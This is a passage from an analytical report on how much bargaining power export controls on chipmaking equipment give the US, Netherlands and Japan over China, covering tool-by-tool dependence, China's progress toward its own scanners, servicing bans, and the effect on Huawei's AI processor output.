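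A better approach is to apply the formula separately to each kind of tool, using σ for switching between makers of the same tool. Different kinds of tool mostly cannot replace one another, since no number of etchers will print a pattern. In the strictest case the scarcest tool then sets the limit for the whole fab. Using each country's largest world market share among the tools described earlier gives these rough figures:

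| Country acting alone | Scarcest tool | Share of supply lost | Output lost at σ = 2 | Output lost at σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Physical vapour deposition | 86% | 86% | 39% |
| Netherlands | Immersion DUV scanners | 90% | 90% | 44% |
| Japan | Tracks | 96% | 96% | 55% |

*With β = 1, and with world market shares standing in for shares of Chinese spending.*

The estimates for the three countries are close, although the countries sell China very different amounts of equipment. Japan ranks first because of its share of the market for tracks, which are a small market by value. The ranking is fragile because the figure for Japan's share dates from about 2021, and Chinese fabs probably buy more Chinese-made tools than the average fab worldwide. One kind of tool can also replace another to a small extent. For example, a fab can make up for a weaker scanner by exposing a layer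 several times, which takes extra deposition and etching. Chip output would also not fall this far at once, because a cut-off stops new purchases but the machines already in the fab keep running.

The formula also assumes that the target is a small economy that can buy whatever it wants at world prices. After a Dutch cut-off, this would mean that Chinese fabs spend their entire scanner budget at Nikon, which sells few immersion scanners and would have to increase its sales to them about tenfold without raising prices. A small country might find enough spare machines, but China would face long queues and higher prices, so even the loss calculated at σ = 5 is probably too low for the first years.

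Size also changes what the imposer wants. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two rival powers that gain from trading with each other while competing for influence over third countries. Each judges a sale partly by its profit and partly by how it would change the two sides' influence over those countries. The loss formula leaves out the effect on influence, so it may miss part of what China would lose if it lost access to equipment.

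### Other ways to measure dependence

Production-network models trace how a disruption spreads from one industry to the next, so they can include the phones, cars and data centres that go unbuilt for lack of chips, which a share of equipment spending leaves out. *Networks, Barriers, and Trade* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2024) provides a general framework of this kind, in which industries buy from one another across borders and prices adjust. An earlier draft found that counting trade in intermediate goods doubles the estimated losses from tariffs. It also found that realistic complementarities between inputs raise the estimated gains from trade, and therefore what a country would lose if that trade stopped.

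Bhattathiripad and Veetil instead keep prices fixed to capture the period just after a break. They model 80 economies with 50 industries each, and cut all trade between one pair of countries at a time. Buyers and sellers turn to their existing partners to replace 70 percent of the trade they lose, and a tenth of the banned trade still gets through. A complete break between the United States and China reduces economic activity by 1.4 percent in China and 0.6 percent in the United States. Nearly two fifths of the Chinese loss comes from lost sales to final buyers rather than from missing inputs.

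Those percentages cannot be used directly in the bargaining formula, which needs both losses in the same units. They also cover all trade, and the model would give a poor estimate for equipment alone. It assumes the same rate of recovery for every product and treats the output of different suppliers within an industry as interchangeable, so in the model an ASML scanner is no harder to replace than an ordinary pump.

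Its way of combining inputs is still useful, because it avoids the jump to total collapse when σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1. Suppose scanners make up a fifth of a fab's tool spending, and a cut-off leaves the fab with 10 percent of its normal supply of scanners and all of its other tools. If σ is 0.5, output is the weighted harmonic mean of what remains, 1/(0.2/0.1 + 0.8/1), or 36 percent of normal, so the fab loses 64 percent of its output. Weighting the shortage by spending would give a loss of 18 percent, and the scarcest-tool rule would give 90 percent. The 64 percent estimate is probably the most believable, since a fab can get a little more out of a scarce tool, but not much.

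Liu and Yang offer a measure that is easier to calculate for many countries. They divide the target's import share in each sector by that sector's trade elasticity and add up the results. They then subtract the imposer's dependence on the target, calculated the same way. This formula comes from an equal-split bargain like the one in the previous section, except that the imposer's loss consists of the target's retaliation. In their basic model, exporters lose nothing when they stop selling. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail where producers charge well above cost, as a company with ASML's market position probably does.

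For chipmaking equipment, their measure has two drawbacks. It uses a straight-line approximation suited to small import shares, so raising control from 85 to 95 percent increases the estimated loss by only 12 percent, compared with 58 percent under the log formula. Their main estimates also use the broadest headings in the customs classification, one of which includes both lithography scanners and washing machines. Their results do support giving more weight to inputs that are hard to replace. Dependence was more strongly linked to later negotiations between governments in sectors with low elasticities, and the link was among the strongest in machinery and electrical equipment.

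Simpler indices need no elasticity. Hirschman's concentration index, now known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of suppliers' market shares. If one supplier's share falls from 95 to 85 percent and a single rival takes the rest, the index drops by 18 percent, while the log loss drops by 37 percent. Network centrality measures how many trade links run through a country or company. ASML could score highly because it buys from many specialised suppliers and sells to every leading chipmaker. But a distributor with many trade links can score just as highly and be much easier to replace. A centrality score also has no units, so it can't be compared with a concession.

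Scoring frameworks add judgement to such data. An analyst might rate each tool by its number of suppliers, the time a replacement would take and the importance of the chips it makes. This suits the broad definition of a chokepoint in *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), which covers both key technologies and points in a supply chain that someone can disrupt or exploit. Scores can include things that trade data miss, such as a machine's need for constant servicing. But the weights are arbitrary, and a tool that scores 8 out of 10 is not worth twice the concession of one that scores 4. Scores are most useful for choosing which tools deserve a proper estimate of L.

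## How soon the target can replace the equipment

A cut-off hurts less each year as the target finds or builds substitutes, so L depends on how long replacement takes. China already makes much of the equipment for some steps of chipmaking and almost none for others. A fab needs equipment for every step, so the time to replace the slowest tool matters more than the average replacement time.

### Progress by type of tool

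Estimates of how much of its chipmaking equipment China makes itself range from about a fifth to over a third. The research firm MIR found that Chinese suppliers' share of spending on wafer-processing tools in China rose from 10 percent in 2021 to 21 percent in 2025, according to 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026). Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives a similar figure for 2025, 23.2 percent. But the China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA) estimated 35 percent, as van Gerven (2026) reported in *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*.

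The figures probably differ because some measure spending and others count machines. According to the Chinese analysis firm Jiwei, quoted in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), Chinese tools account for about 23 percent of what the country's fabs spend on new equipment but 35 percent of the machines they install. The formula for L uses shares of spending, so the lower figures suit it better. They may understate progress, though, if a cheap Chinese etcher does the work of an expensive American one.

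Differences between tools are much larger. The table below compares MIR's figures with estimates by the research firm Bernstein, from Huxiu's *三重需求叠加，国产半导体设备企业迎来“黄金大年”* (2026), and CSIA figures from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

| Tool | Bernstein, mid-2026 | MIR, 2025 | CSIA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 39% | – | – |
| Etching | 31% | 37% | over 40% |
| Cleaning | 29% | 30% | – |
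| Deposition | 27% | – | over 40% |
| Inspection and measuring | 10% | – | 25% |
| Tracks | 6% | – | – |
| Lithography | almost none | – | 18% |

*Chinese suppliers' share of the Chinese market.*

Etching has changed fastest. In MIR's data, the Chinese share was 10 percent in 2021. By March 2026, AMEC, one of the two main Chinese suppliers, had more than 8,300 etching chambers in use on over 180 production lines, according to Huxiu. Customers are still testing its newer tool for cutting very deep, narrow holes. Advanced NAND storage chips need these holes because they stack their memory cells in layers.

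The Chinese storage maker YMTC bought roughly half of its equipment from American suppliers before the US restricted exports to it in 2022, and it is now moving to fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). It wants 70 percent of its tools to be Chinese, but its advanced chips still depend on foreign equipment, as Li (2026) reported in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*. Replacing foreign tools is easier for YMTC than for a processor maker, because stacked memory depends more on etching and deposition than on printing the finest lines.

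Chinese suppliers are gaining abroad too, though less evenly. In *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, Tavenner (2026) found that in 2025 they gained world market share in tools for etching, cleaning and deposition, and in ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into the silicon to change its electrical properties. They lost some share in tools for packaging and testing finished chips.

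Nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased revenue by 13.9 to 49.1 percent in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly failed to keep up, according to *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026). Weak profitability matters less for bargaining than it would in an ordinary market, because Beijing can keep unprofitable toolmakers alive and reportedly approves fab expansions only if at least half of the new equipment is Chinese. Beijing also wants Chinese tools to make up 70 percent of equipment for older types of chip by 2027, according to TrendForce (2026).

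This progress weakens the American position most, since American companies sell mainly etching, deposition and inspection tools. Their position in inspection should last longest. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, names high-end measuring tools and lithography as the areas where the gap still holds China back. Japan's position in tracks looks almost untouched. The earlier calculation used a Japanese share of 96 percent from about 2021, and Bernstein estimates that foreign companies, nearly all of them Japanese, still have 94 percent of the Chinese market.

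China could keep buying as much equipment abroad even as its own suppliers gain market share. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese spending on wafer-processing equipment to grow from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028, and Bernstein expects Chinese suppliers' share of that spending to reach 43 percent by then. If both are right, foreign companies will sell China about $35 billion of equipment in 2028, roughly what they sell it now.

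### Chinese scanners and their imported parts

In July 2026 Reuters reported that a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing immersion DUV scanners. The company took in engineers from SMEE, the older state scanner maker, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the first five soon went to fabs for testing.

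ASML delivers about 130 immersion scanners a year. Its best ones process 330 wafers an hour and align each layer with the one below to within 2.5 nanometres. Aishengna has not published its machine's speed or alignment accuracy. The closest comparison is for Yuliangsheng's earlier prototype, which the Financial Times likened to an ASML model from about 2008.

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). If Aishengna builds 20 in 2027, they would replace less than half of a year's imports even if they worked as well as ASML's, which they almost certainly won't at first.

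TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) reports that some critical parts of the new Chinese scanners still come from Japan, and that delays at Chinese suppliers have slowed production of the rest. So when China replaces a Dutch machine with its own, Japan gains another export it can withhold. Low and colleagues describe a similar dependence on foreign photoresist, the light-sensitive coating. Chinese producers supply less than 1 percent of the kinds that DUV machines use.

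Chinese companies often announce the percentage of parts they source at home, but a high percentage is weak evidence that they can build the equipment without foreign suppliers. SMEE claimed in November 2026 that more than 90 percent of the key components in its new front-end systems were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). If the rest includes the lens or the laser, a supplier of that part can still stop production.

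The earlier table, which gave ASML 90 percent of the immersion market, may also understate the Dutch position. TechInsights data for 2024, which Low and colleagues cite, put ASML's share at 98.7 percent. With that share and σ = 5, a Dutch cut-off would reduce output by 66 percent rather than 44 percent, which moves the Netherlands ahead of Japan.

China has a prototype EUV machine but has not made chips with it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the machine, in Shenzhen, could generate EUV light. Its builders used parts from older ASML machines and second-hand markets, and the people working on it said it would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees.

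A more powerful light source lets a scanner expose more wafers an hour, and China's sources are still much weaker than ASML's. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt source in October 2026. A team in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production machines have about 600. A scanner also needs mirrors, a stage that moves the wafer with extreme precision, and years of testing in a working fab.

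### Good enough chips and the best chips

China can make chips useful for AI or weapons without an EUV scanner. SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips on ASML's immersion scanners using multipatterning, which means exposing layers several times. Chinese chipmakers have also upgraded older ASML scanners to make 7-nanometre chips, according to a Financial Times report cited by CNAS.

Multipatterning lowers yield, the share of chips that work, because each extra printing and etching step can introduce defects or misalign the pattern. Suppose a chip has 20 demanding layers, and printing each one in a single pass leaves 99 percent of the chips intact. Then 82 percent survive all 20. If every layer needs three passes with the same risk per pass, only 55 percent survive and the scanners must make three times as many passes, so the fab gets less than a quarter as many working chips per pass. These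 numbers are illustrative, but they show why a fab can make working chips this way and still struggle to make enough of them.

Cheaper machines offset part of the penalty, since an immersion scanner costs nearly $90 million and an advanced EUV scanner more than $200 million. Yields also improve with practice. Low and colleagues mention that Liang Mong Song, SMIC's co-chief executive, once raised SMIC's yield on 14-nanometre chips from 3 to 95 percent in less than a year. But SMIC has apparently not reached a workable yield at 5 nanometres, where multipatterning is even harder.

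There are at least three replacement times, depending on which chips China wants to make. For older chips, Chinese tools already do much of the manufacturing, and Chinese fabs were running at full capacity and raising prices in the first half of 2026. For 7-nanometre chips, China can keep producing on its ASML machines, but it cannot greatly expand production without more foreign scanners or a better Chinese one. To match TSMC, which now makes 2-nanometre chips, China would almost certainly need EUV.

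Yu (2026), in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, expects the second of these problems to end long before the third. That seems likely, and it weakens a threat to withhold scanners. A target that can live with 7-nanometre chips at twice the price would make concessions worth no more than the extra cost plus whatever it loses from having fewer and weaker chips. But if AI makes the best chips far more valuable than good ones, a long delay in getting EUV could still do the target serious harm.

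### Forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

The most explicit forecast is from Low and colleagues, who estimated in June 2026 when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use. That is much harder to reach than a working prototype. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration tools in 2006, but commercial production with its EUV machines began only in 2019.

Two estimates of when China could make 7-nanometre chips with its own immersion scanners assume that it will take as long as ASML and its customers did. The first counts from the start of development. The first experimental DUV tool appeared in 1988, and TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips with immersion scanners in 2018, 30 years later. The Chinese toolmaker SMEE started in 2002, which gives a date of 2032. The second estimate counts from the first commercial tools of an early DUV type, which ASML shipped in 1991 and SMEE in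 2011. ASML's tool came 27 years before TSMC's 7-nanometre chips, which gives a date of 2038 for China.

The other method starts from the latest machine, Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype, which Low and colleagues judge to be about as good as ASML's scanners of 2007. ASML shipped a scanner capable of 7 nanometres eight years after 2007, and TSMC was using such scanners in volume after 11. At the same pace, China would reach these milestones in 2033 and 2036. The same two methods give 2037 to 2044 for EUV.

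This is a useful check on optimistic announcements, but it relies on a single company's history. The result also depends heavily on the starting date. Adding 27 years to SMEE's founding gives 2029, and adding 30 to the date of its first commercial DUV tool gives 2041. Low and colleagues say China might be quicker because it knows which approaches worked for ASML, has stolen secrets and hired former employees, and has more money and better AI for research. It might also be slower, because its suppliers of optics and lasers have less experience than ASML's had.

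Other forecasts are mostly earlier, but many are for easier milestones. The Swiss bank UBS compares China's present abilities with ASML's in about 2004. It expects China to produce immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years, but doesn't expect a Chinese EUV tool within a decade. The Chinese analyst Xiang Ligang told the Global Times that Chinese lithography would gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030 (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

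| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government roadmap | 2015 | Chinese immersion DUV scanner | before 2025 |
| Chinese government roadmap | 2015 | Chinese EUV scanner | before 2030 |
| ASML's chief executive | 2024 | None given | China is 10 to 15 years behind |
| Chinese government, per Reuters | December 2025 | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
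| Reuters' sources | December 2025 | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | Fully Chinese DUV, pre-commercial EUV | by 2030 |
| Low and colleagues | June 2026 | 7 nm-capable DUV in large-scale use | 2032 to 2038 |
| Low and colleagues | June 2026 | EUV in large-scale use | 2037 to 2044 |
| UBS | September 2026 | High-volume production of immersion DUV | 2028 to 2031 |
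| UBS | September 2026 | Chinese EUV scanner | after 2036 |
| Li | October 2026 | Mass production of Langdao's EUV light source | 2029 to 2031 |
| Xiang Ligang | October 2026 | More competitive Chinese lithography | 2028 to 2030 |

China has already missed some of its targets for lithography machines. It missed its 2015 deadline for an immersion scanner by at least a year and a half, even if Aishengna's first machines count as a success. The roadmap that set this deadline also called for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90-nanometre lithography machines before 2020, but SMEE has barely sold any. SMEE announced a 28-nanometre scanner in 2023, but no fab has put it to use. In March 2025 Chinese media carried claims that Huawei would start trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed them.

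Not every lithography forecast was too optimistic. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported a target of 2027 for mass production of Yuliangsheng's scanner, and Aishengna began building small numbers a year before that target date. For equipment as a whole, China beat its goal of a 30 percent domestic share in 2025 if the CSIA's 35 percent is the right measure, but missed it if share is measured by spending.

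Official claims about lithography deserve particular suspicion. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes a funding system that produces a flurry of projects, many of them redundant or fruitless. A 2026 article co-written by the heads of YMTC and the toolmaker Naura called China's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak". Orders from fabs are better evidence than announcements, especially repeat orders from a chipmaker that has used the machine in production.

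The estimate of bargaining power depends heavily on which forecast is used. Suppose a cut-off of scanners costs China 10 a year and the imposer 2 a year until China has a replacement. If the two sides split the gains from a deal equally, China concedes 4 for each year it would have to wait. That concession would be worth about 8 today if the replacement arrived in 2028, and about 48 if it arrived in 2038. Part of the difference depends on what China considers good enough, since the earliest dates refer to machines that may not be able to make 7-nanometre chips in volume.

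### Do controls speed up replacement?

ASML's executives argue that tighter controls would bring these dates forward. In October 2026 its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said that passing the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. If he is right, using a control reduces the future bargaining power of the jurisdiction that imposes it, because the target will need the equipment for fewer years.

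ASML has an obvious reason to say this, because it expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, which on its July guidance would be roughly €9 billion. That interest is a reason to ask for evidence, and ASML hasn't published an estimate of how much sooner a Chinese scanner would arrive. But the interest doesn't make the claim false. ASML knows the technology and its Chinese customers better than almost anyone, and a Chinese rival would hurt it for decades. Its shares fell 8 percent on the first report of the new Chinese scanners.

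Gregory Allen makes the opposing case in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which uses data up to 2024. He begins with a 2006 Chinese plan that called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. The 2015 roadmap set its targets for DUV and EUV scanners three years before the United States acted against the telecoms company ZTE, a move Allen treats as the start of modern chip controls. He concludes that no change in American policy would persuade China to stop pursuing self-sufficiency.

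Allen found from company accounts that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. He also found that the leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers' combined revenue from China kept rising as the controls tightened. He thinks the most likely reason is that Chinese fabs were stockpiling machines before the next round of restrictions. By his count, Chinese companies still supplied only 9.6 percent of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, although Bernstein put the share at 15 percent.

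Allen also infers from other industries that the difficulty of a technology predicts China's progress better than whether the United States restricts it. China came to dominate solar panels, and the machines that make them, without any American controls on that equipment. It also built a strong electric car industry, with help from Tesla's factory in Shanghai.

This evidence strongly supports the claim that China wanted its own equipment industry regardless of the controls, but it is weaker on whether the controls made that industry grow faster. Research spending could have slowed without the controls, or slowed more, and the eight companies do not include SMEE or Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, where a response would be most likely. Solar panels are also much easier to make than scanners, so they can't show what would have happened to scanners without controls. Allen acknowledges that his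 data cannot settle which explanation is right. He is also not disinterested, as a former Defense Department official who considers equipment controls the most important export controls the United States has.

Some of his own evidence points the other way. Chinese leaders treated the ZTE case as a turning point, and in 2019 YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology from YMTC's supply chain. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, so fear of a cut-off was enough to prompt the effort, as the model by Clayton and colleagues would predict.

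Allen replies that wanting to replace foreign tools is different from being able to. Before October 2022, Chinese toolmakers could usually buy American parts and expert advice, and the controls took much of that away. In his Senate subcommittee testimony, *China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) adds that SMIC ordered an EUV scanner in 2018. He thinks Chinese chipmakers might now be at or near parity with the leaders if SMIC had received it. SMIC would have had less need for a Chinese scanner, but China would also have had better chips and an EUV machine to study.

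The increase in China's domestic share since 2023 fits ASML's argument better, at least for some tools. Between 2021 and 2025 the Chinese share rose by 27 percentage points in etching, where most foreign suppliers are American, and by only 7 points in cleaning, where most are Japanese. One would expect this difference if American controls pushed buyers towards Chinese tools. It doesn't prove that they did, because the Chinese share in cleaning was higher to begin with and Chinese etching companies may have been better.

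Stronger causal evidence comes from rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. China restricted exports of them around 2010. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, compared industries by how much they depended on these metals. They found that outside China, innovation and exports rose in the most dependent industries. Their explanation is that when an input is hard to replace, a shortage makes it worthwhile to invent ways of getting more out of each unit.

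Chinese fabs have done something similar by upgrading old scanners and exposing layers several times. But the companies that responded to the rare earth shortage were often already leaders in their fields, and China's restrictions did not stop them from buying laboratory equipment or hiring experts. A Chinese scanner maker has to catch up while other controls limit its access to parts and advice.

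Controls probably speed up replacement more where a passable Chinese tool already exists. Fabs avoid inferior machines when they can buy good ones, but toolmakers need fabs to use their machines to find the faults. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a Chinese scanner in its fab. A ban on ASML's immersion scanners would leave fabs little choice but to try Chinese ones, just as the first of these arrive for testing. Dassen's warning is therefore more plausible for DUV in 2026 than it would have been in 2022. China has been without EUV machines since 2019 and is already spending heavily to build one, so tighter controls on finished EUV scanners could add little urgency. Controls on parts could still delay that effort.

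If Allen is right, a jurisdiction loses little future bargaining power by tightening controls, because China will replace the equipment as fast as it can anyway. If ASML is right, each new control uses up some of that power. Holding back does not fully preserve it, since YMTC began replacing American tools when it faced only the threat of controls.

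## From withheld machines to lost chips and AI computing

Replacement time determines how many years a cut-off hurts the target. The harm in each year depends on how quickly the loss of machines reduces chip output and on what the lost chips would have been worth.

### Sales bans and servicing bans

A ban on sales only prevents a fab's planned growth, because installed machines keep running. A ban on servicing and spare parts reduces current output. TrendForce explains that lithography, etching and deposition tools need regular calibration, fresh consumables, software updates and repairs from their original makers. It also reported that a maintenance ban would force ASML to withdraw the employees it has working inside Chinese customers' fabs.

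A simple model of a fab's capacity shows the difference:

**capacity next year = (1 − w) × capacity this year + capacity of new machines**

Here w is the share of capacity the fab loses each year to wear and breakdowns. A sales ban removes the last term, while a servicing ban raises w.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Suppose a ban starts at the end of 2025, when SMIC already has the machines for its 2026 expansion. Suppose also that w is zero with normal servicing and 20 percent without it.

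| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 45 | 60 | 80 |
| Sales ban | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| Servicing ban | 45 | 51 | 61 |
| Both | 45 | 51 | 41 |

*Thousands of wafers a month.*

By the end of 2027, SMIC loses about the same amount of output under either ban alone, but the losses begin a year earlier under the servicing ban. Output falls below its starting level only if both bans are imposed.

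The 20 percent is a guess, because nobody has published a measured rate of decline. In 2024 Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that SMIC's best scanners might stop working by 2025 without maintenance and parts. That forecast was never tested, because ASML was still servicing equipment in China in April 2026, although Bits&Chips had reported that the Dutch government would let the company's licences to service its top immersion scanners there expire at the end of 2024.

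The United States already bars its toolmakers from servicing their most advanced machines in China, yet SMIC has kept expanding, which suggests a slower decline. A Dutch ban could do more damage, since etchers may be easier to maintain than scanners, but a collapse within months looks unlikely. TrendForce also expects Chinese fabs to stockpile spare parts and look for other maintenance firms. A year's supply of parts could cancel most of the servicing ban's head start, although parts are of limited use without engineers who can calibrate the machine.

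A threat to stop servicing may also be more believable than a threat to stop sales, because it costs less to carry out. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*, ASML said that a ban on servicing some high-end tools would not significantly change its financial outlook to 2030, since it would affect only a few Chinese fabs. The Netherlands can still make this threat. The United States has largely carried out its own and can now only offer to lift the ban, although the MATCH Act would also stop allied companies from servicing Chinese fabs.

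### Stockpiles and the wait for finished chips

Withholding a machine takes even longer to reduce the supply of AI processors. A fab needs months to install and test a new tool. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC then takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei processor, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. A scanner withheld in January would therefore have added few processors before the following year.

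Stockpiled components can stretch this delay to two years. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Before Washington restricted HBM exports in December 2024, Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend processors. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, expects the companies to use up this stock in 2026.

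Huawei also obtained about 3 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC through a proxy company. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts their combined computing power as equal to that of about 1 million Nvidia H100 processors. That is more than Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire production in 2026.

These delays make a sales ban less effective at getting quick concessions. A target that sees a ban coming can buy equipment ahead of time, and it will feel little of its loss, L, during the first year or two of talks. Much of L comes only after the negotiators would have liked to finish.

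### How many AI processors China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI processors, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million, and each is far more powerful. Huawei's output will match the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Nvidia's will match that of 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Across Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share is at most 6 percent.

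The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, got similar results in December 2025, with estimates of 5 percent for 2025, 4 percent for 2026 and 2 percent for 2027. It argues for keeping export controls, which might be a reason to doubt its estimates, but it deliberately assumed very high Chinese production.

Both estimates compare one Chinese company with one American company. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power China produces, which would put the whole country's output at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, or about 5 percent of Nvidia's. Counting the processors that Google and AMD design would widen the gap again.

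Much of Huawei's production in 2026 also depends on foreign memory:

| Processor | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

*Epoch AI's median estimates. The amounts of smuggled memory are especially uncertain.*

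Epoch AI expects that if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, it will produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. In an optimistic scenario Epoch AI gives for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

Lithography limits how good each processor can be. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei can compensate by using more silicon, but large dies are more likely to contain a defect. If 70 percent of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone chips worked, the same defect density would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. For its 2026 processors, Huawei cut each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, which by the same arithmetic would raise the working share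 from 18 to 35 percent.

Memory limits how many processors Huawei can finish. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei needed at most 20,000 of SMIC's advanced wafers a month to make millions of dies. CXMT, the main Chinese maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), has to expand production much more. SemiAnalysis expects its HBM output to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

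As long as memory is the bottleneck, another ASML scanner at SMIC adds few AI processors, and CXMT's tools matter more. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make etchers that cut the tiny vertical channels connecting the layers of an HBM stack. According to Epoch AI, export controls cover Lam's etchers for this step but not Tokyo Electron's. Japan may therefore have more bargaining power over AI processors in 2026 than its sales of tracks suggest. The Dutch position may start to strengthen again around 2028, when Epoch AI expects the constraint on Huawei to begin shifting from memory supply to the weaker performance of each chip.

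### What a shortage of computing costs

At market prices, these processors are worth very little relative to China's economy. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which is 0.06 percent of China's roughly $19 trillion economy. L can be large only if computing is worth far more to China than its companies pay for it.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, supports export controls and argues that frontier AI increasingly rewards scale, because developers need vast amounts of computing to train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. Chris McGuire, another supporter, makes the related point in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that a country can combine many weaker chips, so its total computing power depends on the quality of its chips multiplied by their quantity. China is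 short on both quality and quantity.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that this way of thinking no longer fits AI, because smugglers get around the controls, developers can improve models without more hardware, and countries benefit from spreading AI through their economies as well as from building the best model. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals.

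The smuggling argument is about enforcement, and it counts against the idea that chips have lost their importance, because buyers would not take legal risks for hardware they could do without. DeepSeek is also doubtful evidence for that idea. According to Epoch AI, it tried to train a later model on Huawei's processors with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete the run and went back to Nvidia. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, perhaps in data centres abroad. Good Chinese models therefore do not show that China can manage with its own chips.

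Chatham House is on firmer ground with algorithms. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. This makes it possible to convert a shortage of computing into a delay:

**delay in years = log(computing gap) / log(yearly gain in efficiency)**

A country with a twenty-fifth of its rival's computing, roughly the gap between Huawei and Nvidia, can match the rival's current models once algorithms have become 25 times more efficient. That takes 2.9 years at the slow rate and about nine months at the fast one. But the rival uses the better algorithms too, so the country remains just as far behind if the computing gap stays the same. More efficient algorithms therefore greatly reduce the harm from a computing shortage if China needs AI that can do a particular job, but they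 help much less if it needs AI as good as America's.

The economic cost depends on how much AI adds to growth. If AI raises output by a steady percentage each year, a delay makes a country poorer by that percentage times the length of the delay. With a gain of 0.1 percent a year and a nine-month delay, China would lose about $15 billion a year. With a gain of 1 percent a year and a delay of 2.9 years, it would lose about $560 billion a year. These growth rates are only illustrations, but the same shortage of chips costs 37 times as much in the second case as in the first. Uncertainty about market shares or SMIC's capacity affects the estimate far less.

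The calculation leaves out the chips needed to run models. Under Chatham House's argument about spreading AI, a shortage of these chips could matter less, because companies may get most of the benefit from small models that run on modest hardware. But it could matter more if hundreds of millions of people use AI all day.

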